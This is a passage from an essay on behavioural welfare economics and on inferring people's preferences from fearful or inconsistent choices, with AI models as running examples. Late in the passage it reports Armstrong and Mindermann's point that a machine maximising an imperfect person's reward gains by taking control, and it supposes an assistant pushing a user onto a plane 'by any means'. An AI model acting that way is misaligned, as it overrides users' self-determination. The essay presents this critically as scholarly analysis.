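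A ranking is useless if it goes in circles, because every option is then worse than some other. P\* cannot go in circles. Suppose the traveller's choices implied that flying ranks above driving, driving above staying at home, and staying at home above flying. If he were offered all three, he couldn't choose driving, because he never drives when he could fly. He couldn't choose to stay at home, because driving is available, and he couldn't choose to fly, because staying at home is available. But he has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for any number of options.

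The guarantee against circular rankings assumes that the domain includes a choice from the full set of options. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) shows that a circle can appear without one. Someone who sees only two options at a time can pick flying over driving, driving over staying at home, and staying at home over flying. If he then chooses to fly when all three are available, the circle disappears because flying and staying at home become unranked, as he has now chosen each when the other was available. The two-answer comparisons used to train a preference model often don't include a choice from the full set, and any circles in them don't show in the model's scores, because scores can't be circular.

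Bernheim wants a ranking to meet three requirements:

- It has no circles.
- It ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available.
- It never says that a person could have done better than an option they chose, if that choice is in the welfare-relevant domain.

Only P\* meets all three requirements. Leaving out one of its comparisons would break the second. Adding a comparison, say x above y, would break the third, because the person must at some point have chosen y when x was available. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, therefore describe P\* as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

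The third requirement means that the second step can't correct anything. If a bad choice gets through the first step, P\* has to respect it.

### The traveller in dollars

An invented example shows how much depends on the first step. When calm, the traveller would pay up to $200 extra to fly rather than drive. After the crash coverage, he would pay up to $150 extra to drive rather than fly. Flying on Friday costs $60 more than driving.

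| What the first step finds | Choices that count | Value of flying over driving | Result at $60 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice rests on an error | Both | −$150 to +$200 | No ranking |
| The frightened choice rests on a false belief about crashes | Calm only | +$200 | Fly |
| The calm choice rests on a false belief about how the flight will feel | Frightened only | −$150 | Drive |
| The frightened choice rests on a false belief, but with the correct figures he would still pay $30 to avoid flying | Calm, and frightened but informed | −$30 to +$200 | No ranking |

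If both choices count, flying is better only if it costs at least $150 less than driving, and driving is better only if flying costs over $200 more. Most real fares fall between these limits, so neither option can be ranked above the other. If the frightened choice is excluded, flying is clearly better, and driving would leave him $140 worse off.

The third row shows that calm people also make mistakes, so a choice does not merit deference just because the person was calm when making it. Research on the hot-cold empathy gap suggests that someone calmly planning a trip may forget how bad the last flight was.

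The fourth row matters most for an assistant. Once the traveller's false belief is corrected, the choice he based on it no longer counts, but he may still be afraid. His next choice is an informed one, and on Bernheim's principles it counts unless something else is wrong with it. The accident figures therefore settle the case for flying only if he chooses to fly once he knows them.

An assistant will seldom have all these numbers. It usually sees one request, made at midnight, and has to estimate what he would choose under other conditions. Bernheim and Taubinsky list ways to fill such gaps, including looking at what well-informed people choose, but they warn that experts may have different tastes. Pilots, for example, know the accident rates well but are also unlikely to be afraid of flying.

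### Where fear belongs

In this framework, fear can be a decision frame, a source of false belief or part of the outcome, and whether a choice merits deference depends on which it is. Bernheim's rule for hunger treats hunger at the time of choosing as part of the frame, because it would no longer apply if someone else made the choice, and hunger at the time of eating as part of the outcome, because a meal is worth more to a hungry person whoever ordered it.

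By the same rule, the traveller's fear on the night of the broadcast is part of the frame, while his fear on the plane is part of the outcome. The dread he would feel between now and Friday is also part of the outcome, since he would feel it whoever had booked the ticket. Bernheim accepts existing economic models in which anxiety about the future lowers a person's present well-being.

If the traveller's fear on the sofa is only a frame, it should be treated like the weather. Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective reason to say that rain distorts decisions and sunshine doesn't, so choices made in either merit deference. To disregard the choice the traveller made while afraid, someone has to show that fear made him misunderstand his options.

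Neglect of probability is a difficult case, because the traveller may know that crashes are rare and cancel anyway. Bernheim's criticism of a study of sales tax suggests how he might treat it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the shelf price included tax than when the shop added it at the till, and the study treated purchases made without the tax on the label as mistakes. But its survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim replies that the label may have made people weigh the cost differently, and that to prove a mistake, the researchers would have had to show that shoppers failed to think of the tax when they were buying. By the same reasoning, an assistant can't dismiss the traveller's choice just because he would cancel as readily if crashes were ten times rarer. It would need some sign that he wasn't thinking of the odds when he chose, such as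 his changing his mind when reminded of them.

A further complication arises if the traveller cares about who makes the decision. In an example that Bernheim and Taubinsky adapt from Koszegi and Rabin, Norma always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She secretly wishes that someone else would give her all of it. None of her choices can reveal this, because whenever she chooses she is responsible. Similarly, the traveller may cancel because he couldn't forgive himself for choosing a flight that crashed, but he would go contentedly if his employer insisted. Asking him what he wants makes him responsible again, so an assistant would never learn this from his requests. Bernheim usually solves this problem by assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing. This assumption makes the method workable,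 but it may be false for some frightened people.

For the user with health anxiety, relief is a real part of the outcome, and any mistake is probably about how long it will last. An assistant could ask how long the previous answer helped, much as Norma's questioner asked about her old tests. A user who remembers ten minutes of relief but is sure this answer will settle the matter for good is probably ignoring evidence they already have. If they expect only ten minutes of relief and want it anyway, they are making no mistake under Bernheim's test. If the same user says the next morning that they wish the assistant had refused, their choices conflict and P\* does not rank the options.

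Fear, treated as a frame, may not change what the woman in hiding chooses. If she would hide her address whether calm or afraid, she never chooses to leave it exposed, so hiding it ranks higher and there is no need to decide which state to trust. But on a good day she might decide that her former partner has lost interest and turn location sharing back on, and that calm choice could be the misinformed one.

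Correcting her beliefs one at a time could also hurt her. Bernheim and Taubinsky discuss people who overestimate compound interest but also care too little about the future, so they save too little. Correcting the overestimate alone would make them save even less. Similarly, the woman might overestimate her former partner's technical skill and underestimate his persistence. If an assistant corrects only the first error, she may drop precautions she needs. Bernheim and Taubinsky would still correct each error, but alongside measures that address the others. An assistant therefore shouldn't reassure her about tracking software without also asking what else he might do.

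### Why addiction is a special case

Bernheim and Rangel have argued that one kind of heated choice should be set aside as a class. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002) proposed that cues in a person's surroundings can trigger "visceral" states in which the brain gives an incomplete picture of the decision, while the person's underlying preferences stay the same. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) modelled addiction on three premises: addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and they know about this weakness and try to manage it.

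Bernheim and Rangel draw partly on neuroscience to argue that some of an addict's choices are mistakes. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine system learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive drugs make it malfunction, so cues associated with the drug produce exaggerated forecasts of reward. A choice made in the presence of those cues rests on bad information about what the drug will deliver, which is characterization failure. Bernheim and Rangel therefore exclude such choices and judge the addict's welfare by choices made under other conditions, such as commitments made in advance.

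Many economists would like to treat other lapses the same way. If Norma plans to have salad for lunch and then orders pizza, they say the pizza reflects a bias towards the present. Bernheim objects that the case against addictive choices depends on a malfunction specific to addiction. Without similar evidence about lunch, the mistake may be the plan, because people planning ahead can think too abstractly about pleasure. He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and suspects that economists who side with the plan may be successful workaholics who want everyone to be like them.

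Frightened choices can closely resemble addictive ones. The crash coverage is a cue, the traveller is in a visceral state, and his forecast may well be exaggerated. But the addiction argument relies on a known fault that pushes forecasts in one direction, and the evidence on fear is much weaker. A rule that set aside every choice made in fear would also set aside those of the woman in hiding. Evidence that fear misleads people in a particular situation could justify a narrower exclusion, perhaps for plans to drive long distances after a plane crash.

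Bernheim argues that a commitment made in advance can't show which state is right, because the person makes it at a distance from the experience and so assumes that the distant view is better. For addiction, other evidence supports that assumption. If the traveller told his assistant in a calm week never to cancel a flight after ten at night, the instruction would be good evidence of what he wants when calm, but his calm view is only one side of the conflict.

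### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is broadly sympathetic to this approach but has two objections to the deference it gives to direct judgments.

First, very few judgments are direct. People seldom want apples for their own sake. Norma wants an apple because it tastes good or is healthy, and she could be wrong about either. She could also be choosing it as a way to have a good snack, a good afternoon or a good life. If only wanting a good life counts as a direct judgment, then nearly every decision is indirect, and a rule protecting direct judgments barely limits what outsiders may do.

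This objection weakens the label more than it weakens Bernheim's test. He agrees that nearly all consumer choices are indirect, and his test is whether the person has understood the consequences. An assistant can tell the traveller the accident rate without settling what he ultimately wants from life. But the objection does show that the scope for deference depends on how often people are well informed, and Sunstein thinks they often aren't.

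The second objection is that deferring to direct judgments means taking sides in an old dispute about welfare. Some philosophers think that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, others that it consists in good experiences, and others that some things are good for people whether they want them or not. Bernheim treats criticism of a direct judgment as a mere difference of opinion. Sunstein finds this too strong, because some ways of living may be bad on any reasonable account. He adds that people may know whether they like something while they are having it, but not beforehand.

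Bernheim's framework can handle the last point, since a wrong prediction about one's own feelings is a faulty indirect judgment. The disagreement about bad lives is harder to resolve. Someone who has barely left home for twenty years because of fear may know that the risks outside are small, predict correctly how frightened they would be, and still prefer to stay in. Under Bernheim's test, there is nothing to correct. Sunstein could say that the person's life is going badly, though he would hesitate, because he thinks the range of good lives is very wide.

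His alternative is a *working presumption* that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of what will promote their own well-being, to the extent that they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Strong enough evidence that a choice makes someone's life go worse can rebut the presumption. He intends it as a rule that people can accept even if they disagree about what welfare is.

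To apply it, Sunstein asks what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they consider the whole decision rather than one part of it. Under the last condition, the traveller would consider the two days of driving as well as take-off.

The two approaches differ on probability neglect. Sunstein counts it among the biases that can defeat people's own ends, so the presumption of deference may not protect a traveller who knows the odds but gives them no weight. Bernheim would require proof that the traveller had misread his options before setting the choice aside. Sunstein's approach catches more real errors, but it makes it easier for outsiders to call a choice biased because they would not make it themselves. He wrote it for regulators, who set rules for millions of people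 and have to rely on what informed people choose on average. An assistant has less justification for guessing what a person would choose if informed, because it can give that person the facts and see what they choose.

### Paternalism about means and about ends

Sunstein draws a related distinction between two kinds of paternalism. *Means paternalism* helps or pushes people towards goals they already have. His model for it is a GPS device, which shows drivers how to reach the destination they chose. *Ends paternalism* replaces people's goals with different ones.

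Means paternalism can still be coercive. Sunstein notes that a ban on trans fats may count as means paternalism if it serves people's wish to be healthy. An assistant that refuses to cancel the flight because the traveller wants to be safe would respect his goal but override his choice. Telling him that driving is more dangerous would serve the same goal and leave the decision to him.

The line between means and ends also depends on how the goal is described. Advising the traveller to fly after all concerns means if his goal is to arrive alive, but ends if his goal is to avoid four hours of terror. Withholding a tenth reassurance serves a user who wants to be free of health anxiety, but it overrules one who wants ten minutes of peace. Almost any interference can pass for help with means if the goal is described as vaguely as "a good life". An assistant can reduce this danger by asking what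 the user is trying to achieve before deciding that the request won't achieve it.

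## Whether undistorted preferences can be recovered from behaviour

An assistant can ask a user what he is trying to achieve, but a developer who trains a model on millions of past choices can't, and people made some of those choices while afraid. Preference purification aims to work backwards from what people did to what they would have preferred without errors of reasoning, which would help the developer if it succeeded. When the traveller's calm and frightened choices conflict and neither rests on a mistake, Bernheim leaves flying and driving unranked, while purification tries to establish which he really prefers.

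Some economists and philosophers doubt that there is always a real preference to find. Two AI researchers have proved that even if there is one, behaviour alone can't reveal it.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification depends on an unlikely picture of the mind. Their argument has five premises:

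1. Purification deals with choices that change with something irrelevant to the person's well-being, such as where a cafeteria displays its cakes.
2. It measures welfare by *latent preferences*, the ones people would act on if they had no limits on attention, information, reasoning or self-control.
3. Latent preferences are people's own judgments about what is good for them. They are not facts that someone else could measure, such as wealth or health.
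4. Latent preferences stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Otherwise they couldn't settle which of two conflicting choices to trust.
5. Since no outside fact makes these judgments consistent, their consistency must come from the person's own reasoning.

It follows that everyone must have a capacity for error-free reasoning that yields a consistent ranking, even when their behaviour doesn't show it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the *inner rational agent*, though they don't accuse economists of believing in a little person inside the head. Purification treats the rest of human psychology as a faulty shell around this capacity. Infante and colleagues think nobody has shown that people have it.

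In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Psychologists can explain the gap by the greater weight that people give to losses than to gains. This explains both figures equally well and gives no reason to call one the true value and the other a mistake.

Even a perfect reasoner might not settle on one value, though an economist might answer that he would. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. His twin, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that doesn't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he breaks no rule of reasoning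 by taking whichever catches his eye. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking for consistency, but he would have to make part of it up, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

The argument does not cover every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, as when a household overpays for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The traveller who drives because he thinks it is safer makes the same kind of mistake, since accident rates, like prices, are facts others can check. The argument applies when he knows the rates and still wants to fly on some days and not on others.

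### Correcting how people weigh probabilities

Neglect of probability falls between these two cases, and one method of purification was designed for something close to it. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. The doctor first fits them to *prospect theory*, a model in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little, then replaces these weights with the true probabilities and chooses the treatment that scores highest.

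Infante and colleagues test the method on a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

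This conflicts with *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in which a gamble is worth the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Let u be the value of a prize to the person, and let nothing have a value of zero. The first choice implies

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

and therefore 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million). The second choice implies exactly the opposite.

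Prospect theory explains the pattern by giving the step from 99% to 100% more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Purification treats the extra weight as an error and removes it. But although the participants choose as if they believed something false, they know the probabilities because the experimenter has just told them.

A model fitted to a traveller's cancelled flights might show that he acts as if one flight in 10,000 crashed. If he believes crashes are that common, putting the true figure into the model corrects a mistake. If he already knows the true figure and cancels anyway, the same correction replaces his attitude to risk with the modeller's.

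Bleichrodt and his co-authors accept that their assumptions are controversial, but defend the method as the best available when someone must decide from poor data. Infante and colleagues don't object to this more modest aim, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor can fit a consistent model to a patient's answers without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Training AI assistants already involves something similar, since a preference model's scores form a consistent ranking even when the raters' judgments don't. That may be a good way to choose between replies, but it doesn't entitle an assistant to tell a frightened user what he truly prefers.

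### Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had counted among the supporters of purification, denied that purification needs an inner rational agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the real Joe are enough to show that he would prefer fruit if he were free of error. Anyone who knows Joe can use them without a theory of how a perfect mind would reason.

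In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by adding details to the story. Joe cares about his health and looks, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he is in front of the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. To call one of these judgements mistaken, Hausman must assume that Joe weighed things correctly in the other. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self doesn't help either, because his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or the counter.

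The traveller could also regret either choice, since at midnight he would wish he had given up the ticket, and after nine hours of driving he would wish he had kept it.

But the reply is weaker when nearly all the evidence about what a person wants agrees. Suppose a woman has saved for a year to visit her daughter, has talked of little else, and has regretted it every time fear kept her at home. If she panics at the gate, a friend could reasonably conclude that she wants to board. The friend might be wrong, but Hausman needs only some cases in which such a judgment is likely to be right. Infante and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that any general method would work for everyone.

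### Consistency without an inner agent

A defence of purification published in 2022 is meant to work without assuming any hidden reasoning. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns only whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, regardless of how they were formed. On this account, a person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of that person whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ as little as possible from the person's actual attitudes.

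For example, structural rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe is both necessary for their aims and up to them. Suppose the traveller intends to take the safest route, believes that flying is the safest and knows that the choice is his. If he intends to drive, his attitudes conflict, and intending to fly instead removes the conflict. This doesn't require assuming that he has a perfectly rational self inside him.

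But the traveller could remove the clash just as easily by giving up the aim of taking the safest route. On this defence, common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is, would break such ties. This makes sense if preferences are only evidence about welfare, as Hausman believes. However, the deciding reason then comes from outside the traveller, so it is harder to say that the result is simply what he wants.

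Checking for consistency also fails to catch the most obvious kind of error, a false belief. A traveller who wants to be safe, mistakenly thinks driving is safer and decides to drive has consistent attitudes. The defence must therefore also require that preferences rest on the relevant facts. For frightened people, this requirement probably matters more than consistency.

### Desires too vague to purify

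The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts much of the criticism of purification but not all of its conclusions. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), she presents supporters of purification with a dilemma. If latent preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would want in better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything would have no wish to read or learn, but reading could still be good for an ignorant person.

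She avoids this problem by treating preferences as conclusions that people reach from more basic desires. The traveller wants to stay alive, to avoid terror and to be on time. His preference for driving is mistaken if it serves those desires badly because he has the facts wrong. On this account, preferences can be mistaken even if there is no inner rational agent, which is consistent with Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgments.

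A person's desires may not add up to a single answer. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives the example of renting a flat. Flat C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on more of these three criteria will choose D over C, E over D and C over E. An estate agent who charged a fee for each switch could keep this person paying indefinitely.

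Thoma grants that a rational person ought to avoid this by settling on one consistent ranking. But the person's desires may leave open which ranking to choose, and until they choose one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them. The *precision fallacy* is to infer, from the fact that people ought to have precise preferences, that their welfare can already be measured precisely.

The traveller may never have decided how many hours of driving he would accept to avoid an hour of terror. If so, his calm and frightened choices are two permissible ways of settling that question, and neither is a distorted version of the other. An assistant that corrected one of them would be interfering with a choice that isn't against his interests, and the correction would probably reflect its developer's values. Thoma suspects that this already happens in economics, where purified preferences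 tend to favour health and a neutral attitude to risk. She accepts that there can be good reasons to favour health, but thinks that anyone who does so should admit that they have stopped deferring to the person.

### An impossibility result

Guilhem Lecouteux, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, has also studied the problem with Ivan Mitrouchev by listing the assumptions that economists make. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies four axioms. In plain words, they amount roughly to this:

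- *Normative individualism*: what is good for people depends on their own preferences.
- *Behavioural context-independence*: people's choices don't change with irrelevant context.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is good for people doesn't change with irrelevant context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: people's choices show what is good for them.

Suppose that the traveller chooses to fly after watching a comedy and to drive after watching the news, and that what he watched is irrelevant. Then the second axiom is false. If his choices always show what is good for him, flying is better for him after the comedy and driving is better after the news, which contradicts the third axiom. So an economist has to give up either the third axiom or the fourth.

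Purification keeps the third assumption and gives up the fourth. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that little justifies the third once people's choices vary with context. It seemed natural when economists assumed that choices were stable, but behavioural research has undermined that assumption.

The conclusion is that there *might* be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones, which is more cautious than the subtitle's description of an impossibility result. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) likewise describe the axioms as "potentially" incompatible. The result also allows corrections in particular cases, such as false beliefs about accident rates. In a later version of the argument, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev warn that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, which they consider the most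 important of these values to keep. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, *consumer autonomy*, that allows people's errors to be corrected.

### Planners and rewards

Even if all these critics are wrong and everyone does have a single set of true preferences, a developer would still have to find them. AI researchers call inferring a person's goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this faces a basic obstacle when people make mistakes of an unknown kind.

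They describe a person with three objects:

- A *policy* π gives the action that the person takes in every possible situation. π(s) is the action in situation s.
- A *reward function* R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it.
- A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's reasoning, including false beliefs and biases.

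A planner p and a reward function R fit the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer could predict what the traveller would do after any news broadcast and at any fare, so watching him longer would add nothing.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

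*Proof.* Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. ∎

The theorem means that behaviour rules out no goal, because for any goal, some pattern of error would lead a person with that goal to do exactly what the traveller does. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π will do so for some reward function, so we can learn very little about the planner from behaviour either.

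Three particularly simple explanations fit any behaviour. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (p_π): produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing and cancels by reflex. |
| Greedy (p_g): picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. |
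| Anti-greedy (−p_g): picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | He wants the opposite of what he does and is wrong every time. |

The first pair fits by definition. The second fits because the action he takes in any situation, π(s), is the one with the highest value of R_π. The third fits because Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel and −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

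The greedy pair is an extreme version of the idea that choices reveal preferences, and the other two are absurd. But reversing both signs also works on sensible explanations. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, so do −p and −R. For example, if a man's behaviour fits wanting to live and misjudging the risks, it also fits wanting to die and being consistently bad at pursuing that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one possible pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

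Anyone who knew Alice could probably tell which it was, perhaps by watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards, but they would still be relying on assumptions about how she reasons. Inspecting her reasoning directly might settle the matter, provided the observer knew which parts of her brain represented the odds and which represented Bob's mood.

### How costly a wrong guess could be

If an assistant can't tell what someone wants, it might try to limit the damage. The loss from following a policy, known as its *regret*, is the difference between the best result possible and the result it gets:

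Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

The assistant's regret is V\*(R) − V(π, R), where π is its policy, V(π, R) is its expected total reward under the reward function R, and V\*(R) is the most any policy could achieve. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

Let R be the reward function with the widest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies, and let M be that gap. The regret of any policy π under R is how far its expected reward falls below the best policy's. Under −R the best and worst policies change places, so the regret of π is how far its expected reward under R exceeds the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

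For instance, suppose flying is worth 1 to the traveller and cancelling is worth −1, or the reverse. An assistant that guesses wrongly leaves him 2 worse off than the right choice would. Tossing a coin leaves him 1 worse off on average, whichever he prefers, and no policy has a smaller average loss in the worst case.

This is a worst-case limit, and most of the goals it allows are extremely unlikely. Nobody thinks the traveller cancelled in a failed attempt to crash, but an observer needs prior assumptions about what people usually want and how they usually go wrong to dismiss that possibility.

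### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether this rule could fix the method. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three absurd explanations consist of the policy and a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is hardly more complex than the original.

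A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour is probably much longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. It would also have to specify what counts as an error, which people disagree about. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about what was rational in Allais's puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

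This last step is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture, because a proof would need an exact definition of a "sensible" explanation, and finding one would solve much of the problem. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But changing the measure of simplicity doesn't easily repair the method. The absurd explanations are still among the simplest when the measure counts the program's running time as well as its length.

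People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as reasonable. A developer who wants an assistant to recognise when fear has distorted a choice has to supply some of these assumptions.

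### False belief or dread

The traveller's case shows how far modest assumptions can go. To keep the road out of it for now, suppose that his alternative to flying is a slow train with no risk. Flying would save him time worth $100, and he values avoiding death at $10 million. He refuses to fly. Here are three explanations, all with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Value he puts on flying now | After he hears and believes the true risk | Is flying better for him? |
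|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks the risk of a crash is 1 in 10,000 | $100 − $1,000 = −$900 | $100 − $1 = $99, so he flies | Yes, by $99 |
| He knows the risk is 1 in 10 million, but the dread would cost him $150 | $100 − $1 − $150 = −$51 | −$51, so he still refuses | No, it is worse by $51 |
| He knows the risk, but fear makes him act as if flying cost $150 more than it does | −$51 | −$51, so he still refuses | Yes, by $99 |

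Accurate information separates the first explanation from the other two. This assumes, among other things, that he wants to live, that he believes the figure, and that he isn't agreeing to fly just to please the assistant. If he still refuses, he may not trust the assistant, or he may have both overestimated the risk and dreaded the flight enough to pay $150 to avoid it. In that case he would refuse before and after the correction, even though it had removed a real error.

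Information can't separate the second explanation from the third, because the man does the same thing under both, at every fare and whatever anyone tells him about accidents. The explanations differ only in whether the $150 belongs in the reward function, as a cost to respect, or in the planner, as a fault to discount. Bernheim makes a similar point using three people who agree on a model of choice but disagree about welfare. Better predictions would not end such a disagreement, because the people involved already make the same predictions.

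If the traveller has flown before, an assistant might learn more by asking how he felt once he was in the air. If he remembers being calm after ten minutes, he is mispredicting his feelings, and $150 is probably too high a price for the dread. If he remembers four hours of misery, $150 may be about right. But even a perfect record of his feelings wouldn't show how much an hour of misery ought to count against an hour saved.

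If he would drive instead of taking the train, the risk of dying on the road must be included again. That risk is about one in 190,000 for a thousand-mile drive, and avoiding it is worth about $53 to someone who values avoiding death at $10 million. This is just enough to change the second answer, with flying now ahead by about $2. An assistant that took his dread seriously but didn't mention the risk of driving would leave him with the wrong choice by his own standards.

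The third explanation is the most dangerous for an assistant to adopt too readily. If it concludes that the traveller's fear is only a fault, it gains $99 for him by getting him onto the plane by any means. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in general, a machine that aims only to maximise an imperfect person's reward does better by taking control than by letting the person make mistakes. They point out that their mathematics does not account for self-determination. A developer would have to add it separately, and it would still matter even if the assistant had inferred the traveller's preferences correctly.

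### Models of biased choice

Researchers have tried to address the problem by building assumptions about human error into their models. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences and some specific biases at the same time. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, is tempted and eats there instead. A model that assumes rational choice would infer a preference for doughnuts. Their model could also allow for the possibility that the person preferred the café but gave too much weight to immediate pleasure. It could do so only because its designers had decided in advance that this kind of impatience was a bias.

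In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They started by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjusted a model of how people plan to fit the behaviour of simulated people with various biases. Learning this model could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the flexible model they used was less accurate than an exact planner, and that loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning. They concluded that developers would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

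In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured how much inferences about a person's preferences depend on modelling their biases correctly. When they treated systematic bias as random error, as most preference models do, the inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. But when they modelled the bias correctly, they could sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a rational traveller takes the plane whether he cares a little about safety or a lot, so his choice doesn't show how much he cares. A fearful traveller might show this by how far he will go to avoid flying, if the observer knows exactly how fear affects his choices.

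That condition is hard to meet because fear doesn't affect everyone's choices in the same way. If a developer built in a fixed correction for frightened users, it would be right for some of them but would underestimate the danger to the woman hiding from her former partner, whose fear is accurate.

People may also still be finding out what they want. In 2019 Chan and colleagues studied a machine that helps someone choose between options whose rewards the person discovers only by trying them. The machine observes the choices but not the rewards. It can help more if the person's choices clearly reflect what they have just experienced, even if choosing that way would leave them worse off without the machine. A traveller who always cancels his flights never finds out how flying would have felt, so an assistant can learn very little from his choices.

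## What a person would want if informed and calm

We can't tell from the traveller's behaviour whether his dread should count as a real harm to him or be discounted as an error. Philosophers have long asked instead what he would want if he knew the facts and could think about them clearly. This is his *idealised preference*. Purification in economics tries to remove the errors from choices people have already made, whereas these philosophers imagine what the person would choose in better conditions. They disagree about which conditions are better, so the same fear can count for nothing on one account and for a great deal on another.

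### Informed desire

The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick gave an early version of this idea in the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). He considered what "good" could mean if it depends on desire. It would have to mean what people would want if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like, and not simply whatever they happen to want.

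The traveller needs the emotional half of the forecast as well as the intellectual half. Even if he memorised the accident rates, he would still have to feel in advance what take-off is like, and the third hour in the air, and the second day at the wheel. An accurate forecast would include any terror he would really feel on the plane, so Sidgwick's test keeps that terror. It removes only the terror that he expects but would not feel.

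Sidgwick also thought that his feelings in a year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could predict both equally well. This counts against the tenth request for reassurance if it brings ten quiet minutes but makes the month worse. He thought a person's good depended on reason as well as information. He defined it as what the person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which allows reason to criticise a desire that knowing the facts would not change.

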